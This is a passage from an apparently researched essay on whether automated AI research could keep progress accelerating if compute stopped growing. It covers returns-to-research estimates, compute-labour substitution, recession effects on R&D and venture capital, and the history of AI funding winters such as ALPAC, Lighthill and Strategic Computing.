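The rival view is that AI systems that do research could keep progress accelerating even if compute stopped growing. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a hypothetical AI system that can do everything a human researcher does and writes one paper a month. Doubling the system's efficiency takes two papers' worth of ideas, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two copies.

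Suppose ideas get harder to find so quickly that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18. Two copies need three months for the six papers, and four copies need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows. If those two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Growth is exactly exponential when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

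In Jones's equation, the amount of AI labour on a fixed set of chips is proportional to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β),

as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains. Growth accelerates if the exponent is above 1, so λ must be larger than β. The condition is therefore that the return to research, λ/β, exceeds 1.

Estimates of the return fall on both sides of that line. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson's own guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, partly because efficiency measures miss some improvements in what models can do. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical data come from a period when researchers had more compute every year, so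 some of the past progress in algorithms may have come from the extra chips.

Even a return below 1 could allow a year or two of fast progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month and the return were 0.7, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing. A forecaster could easily mistake the start of this burst for lasting acceleration.

### The condition before full automation

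AI doesn't yet do all of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for partial automation. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI's own contribution can keep the growth rate rising while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens when

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1.

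They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimated from Epoch AI's data that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must therefore double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

The best available estimate of the actual effect is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's productivity, not total research effort. If total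 research speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed, as in Greenblatt's estimate, the gain falls to about 5% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. The table shows recalculated values for several estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
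|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With a tenfold yearly gain, the 9% figure would already be above the threshold. But this estimate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation, because a tenfold gain alone would add 15 points a year to the ECI, while the record has risen by about 14 a year since September 2024, including the effect of growing training compute. The lower estimates of algorithmic progress therefore look more plausible in this calculation, and acceleration was probably not self-sustaining when Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September.

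However, they expect AI's effect on research to grow. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the newest models may contribute much more per point than the early ones did. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Economic growth can also speed up AI progress by paying for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop alongside others in which progress in one research sector helps the rest. Growth becomes superexponential if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The date shouldn't be taken literally, but the result shows how loops that are too weak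 to cause explosive growth alone can do so in combination.

A funding shock would weaken some feedback loops more than others. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips also requires factories and buyers for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If investors lost confidence, chip production could stop growing while the models were still improving, and acceleration would depend much more on software.

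The standard equations may also overstate the strength of feedback. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can only divide a project into so many useful parts. Ord points to the time between one model and the successor it helps build. If that time can't keep shrinking, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date.

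### Whether AI labour can replace compute

If a company has many AI researchers but little compute for experiments, how much the extra researchers help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Labour can make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping.

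The table shows total research effort, relative to the starting level, when labour increases and compute doesn't. It gives the two inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that lost half its experimental compute could hire unlimited AI researchers and only get back to where it started. At an elasticity of 2, it would need about 1.7 times its original labour to recover.

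In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee, and they did. Each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58.

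Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the best current models, because a small experiment may reveal little about a very large model. The best models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute, as if they couldn't replace the experiments with people. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies can't substitute people for compute at all.

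The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson give reasons to think they don't always have to. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts or stop unpromising ones early. But some methods work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them.

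The data can't settle the question, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which makes the second estimate especially weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may define training differently, but they show how little outsiders know. The first estimate is also doubtful, because adding training compute to the analysis changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version was right.

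Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

METR's July 2026 study of the contest to train a small language model quickly gives some direct evidence of what extra AI labour can do. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that buying more AI labour of the same quality was a poor substitute for people at the time, at least on a task that skilled volunteers had already worked on for two years. Better models might find improvements that these agents missed.

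### Algorithms that need scale

Compute might also limit the value of the algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues summarise, found that algorithmic efficiency in the first phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that three improvements that work at any scale together cut compute needs about 3.5-fold, even on a small model, while improvements that depend on scale can cut them 10- to 50-fold or more for developers with enough compute.

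If most gains from better algorithms depend on large amounts of compute, separating progress into a compute share and an algorithm share understates the effect of a funding cut. Developers would keep the better algorithms but have too little compute to get their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the amount of training compute limits how far algorithms can raise capability. Once compute stops growing, capability eventually stops improving too, however good the research is.

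They also give a reason for doubt, which is that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well on the chips they had. We can't tell from the history of a boom how successful that search would be, but it would probably take time, so a brief funding cut might slow progress more per year than a long one.

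### A tenfold cut

The AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, estimates the effects of more severe shocks. With one set of inputs, AI that can fully automate coding arrives in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. Progress that would have taken three years takes twelve, so it averages a quarter of its normal speed, as if three quarters of it depended on growing compute. The result is very sensitive to when compute stops growing.

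A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the model to examine what would happen if a company lost 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. The company would keep its best existing model, so its capability wouldn't fall tenfold. But a better algorithm makes only later training runs more productive, and the company would have a tenth as much compute for them.

Progress therefore slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers as better algorithms accumulate. If research effort falls by a factor *q*, the lasting slowdown *N* is

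N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 1 and research effort falls fourfold, progress becomes about 6.3 times slower. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very quickly, *N* approaches 10, because algorithms can't make up for the lost compute. If the difficulty hardly rises, *N* approaches *q*.

The simulations gave a slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8, compared with a company whose compute stays level. The slowdown would be larger compared with a company whose compute keeps growing. The simulations also treat training as one continuous run. If a new design required the company to restart training from scratch, having only a tenth of the compute would set it back even further.

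## What recessions do to research spending

Recessions are the most familiar cause of cuts in research spending. Economists disagree about whether firms should do less research in a recession or more. Spending is procyclical if it rises in booms and falls in recessions, and countercyclical if it does the reverse.

### The opportunity-cost argument

The case for doing more research in a slump goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in the 1930s. An engineer working on a future product can't help make the current one, which costs the firm sales in a boom. In a slump, the firm has few orders to fill, so it loses little by putting the engineer on research. The economy may also have recovered by the time the research pays off.

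Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, turned this argument into a small model. A firm divides its money between equipment, which pays off now, and research, which pays off later. Its most profitable choices are

equipment = a / d and research = E(a′) / c,

where *a* is the strength of sales now, E(a′) is their expected strength in the next period, and *c* and *d* set how quickly the costs of each investment rise. A slump lowers expected sales too, because bad times tend to last, but it lowers them by less than current sales.

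Suppose *a* is 1.2 in a boom and 0.8 in a slump, current conditions have a 75% chance of continuing, and *c* and *d* are both 1. In the last column of the table, the firm can't borrow, so it can spend no more on research than it earns from its equipment.

| | Boom | Slump, with credit | Slump, without credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Research | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Research relative to equipment | 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.80 |

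In the model, a firm that can borrow cuts research by 18% in the slump but cuts equipment by a third, so research becomes a larger share of its investment. A firm that can't borrow cuts research by a third and puts more into equipment to raise cash. Research falls in both cases, even though the model starts from the opportunity-cost argument. Studies disagree partly because some measure the amount of research and others measure its share of investment.

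In a slump, firms give up less production when they do research, but they also expect a smaller reward from it. Ouyang (2010), in *Virtue of Bad Times and Financial Market Frictions*, shows that even firms with enough credit do more research only if the first effect is larger.

### Why firms with plenty of cash cut research

Research spending usually falls in recessions. In *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, Barlevy (2005) examined the research and development (R&D) that American companies paid for and carried out themselves between 1954 and 2002. He tracked inflation-adjusted spending and the number of scientists and engineers, because changes in the price of research can distort the spending figures. At least one of these two measures dipped in almost every recession. The exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at its earlier rate.

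The slowdown in R&D growth during recessions seems to have causes beyond firms running short of cash just as banks become reluctant to lend. Barlevy examined listed companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million, roughly the top third on each measure. If credit were the whole problem, these companies should have maintained or increased their research. Instead, their R&D growth dipped more clearly in recessions than overall R&D growth did, and it fell in the early 1980s too.

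Barlevy's own explanation is that rivals learn from a new idea and build on it, so the inventor may profit from it only briefly. Firms therefore want to bring out new ideas when customers are spending. They tend to file patents soon after a discovery, rather than doing the research in a slump and keeping it secret until the next boom. If he is right, firms should also use recessions for improvements that teach their rivals nothing, such as installing widely available machines or training workers in established skills. Barlevy cites studies that found this pattern.

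His results matter a lot for total spending because firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of company-funded R&D between 1957 and 1998. They also suggest that easier borrowing would not be enough to protect research in a recession. Barlevy considers a temporary subsidy instead, but warns that firms might take the money without making a serious effort.

### When small firms run short of credit

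Aghion and colleagues studied much smaller firms, using Banque de France records on about 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004. The median company had around 30 employees. They treated missed payments to suppliers as a sign of credit trouble. French banks must report these within four business days, and other banks can then see them. About 7% of firms missed a payment in a given year, and those firms received less new bank lending the year after.

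Across the whole sample, when sales fell 10%, research's share of investment, which averaged 5%, rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Firms that had missed a payment the year before reduced the share when sales fell and didn't make up for the cut when sales rose, so swings in sales lowered their average research spending. The effect appeared mainly in industries that depend on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as collateral.

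The published version, *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012), summarises the result as R&D investment being countercyclical without credit constraints. The 2008 version shows that R&D's share of investment rises in downturns under those conditions, but the amount does not. R&D investment fell when sales did, though much less than physical investment. A 10% fall in sales reduced a firm's yearly R&D investment by about 0.15% of its existing research stock, and its yearly physical investment by about 1.3% of its existing capital.

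The evidence that credit trouble hurts research is stronger than the evidence that other firms turn to research in bad times. Because a firm's investment can affect its sales, as well as the reverse, Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis using only changes in sales they could trace to exchange rates and foreign demand. The effect of credit trouble became larger, while the shift towards research at other firms was no longer statistically significant.

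Ouyang found a similar pattern in 16 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1998. Only petroleum refining had countercyclical R&D, and it also had by far the strongest finances. This fits the theory, although a single industry is weak evidence.

Aghion and colleagues also challenge Barlevy's view of credit, pointing out that past cash flow did affect how a firm's research responded to the business cycle in his later estimates. Both accounts could be right if large firms cut research mainly because it looks less profitable in a recession, and small firms mainly because they can't pay for it.

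### The 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 crisis reduced both sales and credit. Burger, Sedgley and Tan (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Corporate R&D*, tried to separate the two effects using data on 19 advanced economies from 1982 to 2011. An unexpected fall in either output or credit reduced company R&D, but together these shocks explained only about 8% of the variation in R&D growth over ten years.

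In their simulation, the crisis left R&D spending by American companies $26 billion, or about 10%, below its earlier path by 2011. Actual spending followed the simulation fairly closely until 2010 and then dropped further. R&D spending had been growing at about 3.9% a year, so a 10% gap equals about 2.7 years of growth.

Burger and colleagues call the gap permanent, but their model, like the random walk model of computing costs, assumes that every shock is permanent. Their data end in 2011, so they could not check whether companies later caught up.

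### Which start-ups lose their funding

Young companies often depend on venture capital (VC), money from investment funds that buy stakes in start-ups. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared VC records with 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage deals hardly changed.

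In normal times, a patent from a VC-backed firm was about 2.5 times as likely as an average patent to be among the 1% most cited by later patents, but in recessions it was only twice as likely. The decline came from early-stage firms, whose patents also drew on a narrower range of fields and relied less on academic research during recessions. A given firm's patents didn't get worse, which suggests that the mix of firms changed.

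Several findings suggest that start-ups in a recession are short of money rather than good ideas. Early-stage firms that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no drop in patent quality. Early-stage investment fell by similar amounts in most industries, including those, such as biotechnology, where demand depends little on the business cycle. Investors also made a larger share of their deals with companies they already partly owned, which suggests they were saving cash to keep those companies alive.

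The pandemic recession of 2020 was a useful test because it started suddenly. Weekly early-stage venture capital (VC) deals were 34% lower in the four months after it began than in the five months before, while late-stage deals held up much better. The industries whose share prices fell furthest weren't the ones that lost the most VC deals. In the current version of *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, Howell and colleagues trace the long-run pattern to start-up hubs, where during downturns investors move towards less innovative firms that are closer to making a profit.

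Booms have the opposite effect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first VC money between 1985 and 2004. About 20% of those that started in a quiet quarter for investment went bankrupt, compared with 35% of those that started in a busy one. But the successful start-ups from busy quarters were worth more when they went public and had more patents and citations, so the higher bankruptcy rate doesn't necessarily mean that investors were careless.

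Busy quarters might just be when promising but risky technologies appear. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. These funds buy established companies, but pension funds and universities tend to finance them together with VC funds. Buyout fundraising can therefore raise the supply of VC for reasons that have little to do with new technology. The result held and was strongest among experienced investors. Extra money seems to make them more willing to try unusual ideas.

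A downturn may therefore damage research more than the fall in total spending suggests, because the most original projects lose funding first. Governments committed many billions of dollars to VC-backed firms in 2020. Howell and colleagues acknowledge in VoxEU's *Venture capital backed innovation and recessions* that their findings can't show whether such support benefits the public more than cash grants to people in hardship.

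Venture capital can also fall sharply without a recession. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, describes large inflows of venture capital as related to the business cycle and the stock market but distinct from both.

### Inventors and laboratories in the Great Depression

In the 1920s, independent inventors produced about 70% of American patents. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compared counties where many banks suspended business during the Depression with less affected counties in the same state. Independent patenting fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted 70 years. Inventors who were young or had little experience suffered most.

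But most of the missing patents were of lower quality, and large firms in the harder-hit areas patented more, especially through young and inexperienced inventors. An earlier version of the study, *Crisis Innovation*, found no observable change in the number of later citations despite the fall in patents, so counting patents alone would exaggerate the damage. The Depression sped up an existing shift from independent invention to company research.

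Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that the period from 1929 to 1941 was the most innovative of its length in American history. His main evidence is multifactor productivity, a rough measure of technology that compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. Outside farming, it grew by 2.3% a year over that period, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year between 1919 and 1928.

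The productivity result depends on the choice of years. Productivity usually rises as an economy recovers, so Field compares two years near the top of the cycle. An older estimate of 1.6% annual growth stopped in 1937, when 14% of workers were still unemployed. Field's choice of 1941 as the end year is reasonable because unemployment was lower by then and most wartime spending was still to come.

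The Depression may not have caused the progress. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives three main reasons for the rise in productivity: factories finished switching to electric power, governments built roads, bridges and dams, and research expanded. Factories had done most of the switching in the 1920s, and the construction was largely publicly funded.

The growth in company research during the Great Depression is the most relevant part of this history for AI. The number of people in R&D rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, when company research was still young. AI research is also young and growing fast, so a recession would not necessarily make it shrink. Unlike the laboratories of the 1930s, however, AI laboratories need a new generation of expensive equipment every year or two.

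### Lost spending, lost results and lost time

A 10% cut in spending doesn't necessarily reduce useful results by 10%. If λ, the allowance for duplicated work in Jones's equation, is 0.5, 10% less effort slows progress by only about 5%. The actual loss depends on which projects end. In the Depression, the projects that ended were often the weaker ones, but in recent recessions venture capitalists have turned away from more original projects.

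Even a permanent gap in research spending can delay technology by only a fixed amount. If American company R&D stayed 10% below its old path after 2008 but grew at the old rate, technology would eventually settle about 2.7 years behind where it would otherwise have been.

A short recession can have other long-lasting effects. In 2006, the economists Diego Comin and Mark Gertler proposed a model of "medium-term" business cycles in which firms develop and adopt new technology more slowly in a slump, so productivity stays low well after demand recovers. The long decline in independent invention after the Depression shows that a crisis can also break up local networks of inventors and investors that don't re-form when funding returns.

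The same percentage gap causes a much shorter delay in AI because its inputs grow so fast. AI computing power doubles every seven months, so a 10% shortfall equals only about one month of growth. The length of an interruption therefore matters far more than a small drop in the total.

### When the main cost is computing equipment

Most of these studies measure research in which salaries are a large part of the cost. Aghion and colleagues note that researchers' wages vary less over the business cycle than other research investment, and the firms they studied cut equipment spending more sharply than research spending. AI companies spend most of their money on computing equipment, so their research spending may respond to a recession more like equipment spending than like payroll. Evidence from the Depression also suggests that reliance on equipment makes research more vulnerable. In *Did Bank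 Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Nanda and Nicholas found that banking trouble reduced the amount and quality of companies' innovation, particularly in capital-intensive industries. The national effect was limited because enough research firms were in other industries or in areas with healthier banks. AI research would lack this protection if AI companies all depend on the same few sources of money.

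AI research could also increase in a slump, because companies can use many of the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. If customers used AI less, companies could move the spare chips to research at little extra cost. This is an unusually direct version of Schumpeter's argument. But the gain would happen only once, because using spare chips for research wouldn't pay for the next generation of chips.

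Barlevy's results show that large cash reserves don't guarantee steady research. His explanation may apply strongly to AI companies, because competitors catch up quickly, as OpenAI did with Anthropic in November. A company that expects to profit from a new model for only a few months has less reason to pay for it while customers are cutting back. But if it expects a large, lasting reward from reaching more advanced AI first, it has reason to keep spending through the recession.

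We can't use averages across thousands of firms to predict which of these motives will matter most at a handful of companies. One company's decision to cancel or continue a large data centre could noticeably change the total, and may depend more on that company's debts and contracts than on the wider economy. Credit trouble and the loss of early-stage VC are better guides to what would happen to small AI start-ups.

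These studies also mostly treat the slump as having causes outside research. If disappointment with AI itself set off an AI downturn, past collapses in AI funding would be a closer comparison than an ordinary recession.

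## Past cuts and surges in AI funding

AI research has gone through two long periods of scarce funding, which researchers call "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another starting in the late 1980s. Governments paid for most of the field's research in those decades. In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), originally called ARPA.

### The ALPAC report

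In the 1950s and 1960s, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translating Russian texts by computer. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to advise them. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), estimated that the research had cost about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996) thought $12–13 million was more likely, because the total included computer equipment and some linguistic research that had little to do with translation.

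The committee found that the machine translations were poor and that there was little need for them. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Machine translations corrected by Air Force staff cost $36 per thousand words, compared with $33 for work by outside translators. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work in Washington, where the employment service had no requests for a full-time translator.

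ALPAC wanted to redirect the funding more than end it. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, compared with the average of $2 million a year that ALPAC estimated the agencies had spent on machine translation. But Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research, and most people remembered that. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and interest in the subject became almost shameful.

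The cut looks less sudden project by project, because the field was already losing funders before ALPAC's report. The universities of Washington and Michigan ended their projects in 1962, and Harvard ended its project in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised, received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Texas started again in 1978 with money from Siemens, the German engineering company.

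Around 1990, IBM researchers made an important advance in machine translation by applying statistical methods from speech recognition to the Canadian parliament's bilingual records. These methods needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1966. Steady funding might have led to this advance sooner, but probably not twenty years sooner.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, Senator Mike Mansfield, who championed the rule, objected that university scientists depended on the armed forces for as much money as they got from the NSF.

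The Mansfield Amendment removed little money directly, though histories of AI often treat it as a turning point. In its June 1970 review, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, reported that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Those projects accounted for $8.8 million of that year's research money, or about 2%. The eventual loss was larger, because many of them would have received more money in later years. *Physics Today* reported a separate cut of 13–15% to the Defense Department's basic and applied research budget for the same year.

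DARPA didn't disqualify any of its projects. Its managers had reviewed them for military value in 1967 and 1968, before Congress acted, and GAO thought the agency had interpreted the law broadly. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. But DARPA's managers now had to justify AI research by its immediate military use, and they demanded more progress reports and more tangible results.

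The new demands hurt speech recognition research. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and it planned to fund another five. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to meeting the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA cancelled the second five years and didn't fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, although IBM and other companies continued their own research.

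### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey AI. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding on grant requests and that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

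The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and comments from four other scientists, including Donald Michie, who had started AI research at Edinburgh ten years earlier. Lighthill approved of AI as a tool for automating factories and studying the brain, but he dismissed AI research for its own sake and was especially critical of robotics. Despite the other scientists' replies, money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts, and the shortage lasted almost a decade.

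The council may have wanted this outcome from the start. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his survey was supposed to be independent. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so the council could have guessed his opinion of a field with few practical results.

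British AI research shrank but did not disappear. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* divides the field's development there into four periods of about ten years, three of them after the Lighthill report. Some researchers left the country. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied at Edinburgh and worked on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units), moved to California after struggling to find funding in Britain.

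Lighthill's influence on American funding is less certain. According to the National Research Council, his criticism led the Defense Department to set up its own panel, after which DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a direct military purpose. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to robots. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel said Lighthill had no effect in the United States. DARPA had already been moving towards military applications since 1967.

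### The boom and bust of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which would use many processors at once and specialise in logical reasoning. The ministry spent roughly $400 million. Its researchers built working machines, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers were improving so quickly.

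The project had a larger effect abroad, where governments feared that Japan would take the lead in computing. Britain started the Alvey Programme, which ended the funding shortage that followed Lighthill's survey. In the United States, DARPA announced plans to spend $1 billion over ten years on the Strategic Computing Program. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) dates the program to 1983–1993. DARPA chose three military goals: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system to help the Navy manage air battles.

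The National Research Council's figures for federal spending on AI, in millions of dollars, show how much the programme added.

| Year | Basic research | Other applied research | Strategic Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44 | 13 | 49 | 106 |
| 1985 | 63 | 31 | 63 | 157 |
| 1986 | 82 | 55 | 116 | 252 |
| 1987 | 86 | 80 | 92 | 257 |
| 1988 | 86 | 73 | 115 | 274 |

Total spending grew 2.6-fold in four years, and private investors followed. Start-ups sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, for example to diagnose a fault in a machine. Other companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research.

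Lisp machines lost their market within a few years because companies such as Sun Microsystems quickly developed general-purpose workstations. A small change in knowledge or working practice could make an expert system obsolete, and buyers began to doubt what the technology could do. Strategic Computing's contractors struggled to meet their most prominent milestones, partly because the goals required fundamental advances that extra money didn't produce on schedule.

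DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Between 1991 and 1996, the annual budget that included its remaining basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million.

This second winter hurt AI companies more than it hurt the technology. The number of AI-related patents granted in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in patent rules explain part of the rise. By the late 1990s, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and companies had built many smaller ones into ordinary software.

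Some of the boom's spending also produced useful results later. DARPA contracts from 1986 onwards supported Dragon Systems, a small company that launched successful dictation software in 1997. A program for scheduling military transport was so useful in the 1990–91 Gulf conflict that a former DARPA director reportedly said it had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. He was not a neutral judge, but one such success can make up for many failed projects.

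### DARPA's shift away from universities

Between 2001 and 2004, DARPA cut its annual funding for computer science at universities by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million. The agency confirmed these figures in 2005 in response to questions from Senate staff. *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) reported that the agency's total computer science budget rose slightly over the same period, from $546 million to $583 million. The universities' share therefore fell from 39% to 21%.

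Almost all of the drop came after 2002, when universities still received $207 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. These figures exclude universities' work as subcontractors, so part of the drop could reflect a change in contracts rather than a loss of research.

The Computing Research Association's *Concerns about the Status of the Federal Effort in IT R&D* (2005) argued that DARPA's changes had discouraged universities from taking part in its research. The association also published DARPA's five reasons for the decline in university funding. The agency had moved from supercomputing research to building supercomputers, and it was paying for less unclassified research on information security. Classified computer science had grown, but universities received none of that money. Congress had ended a group of surveillance projects, and universities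 lost $11–12 million a year as a result, about an eighth of the total decline. DARPA also said that research into intelligent software had matured and was ready to be integrated into larger systems. That now looks like a serious misjudgement, because the most important advances in AI were still to come.

The NSF had to provide more of the funding. In 2004 it provided 86% of federal money for basic computer science research at universities, and a smaller share of applicants to its computing programmes received grants. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the success rate would have been much lower if the government had not doubled the NSF's computing budget between 1999 and 2002. That increase came just before the other funder withdrew.

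DARPA kept funding AI in these years. In 2003 it began funding a large project, led by SRI, to build a digital assistant, and some of that work later went into Apple's Siri. The universities objected to the kind of research DARPA funded, which was increasingly short-term and secret.

### How much time the winters cost

People who think the winters set AI back many years can point to long gaps in funding. Speech recognition went eight years without large DARPA programmes, basic AI research in Britain was short of money for almost a decade, and funding for American machine translation took about two decades to recover. Neural networks may be the strongest case. They fell out of favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks, and again for much of the 1990s and early 2000s. The networks that transformed AI after 2012 relied heavily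 on ideas from the 1980s, so more researchers might have made them work sooner.

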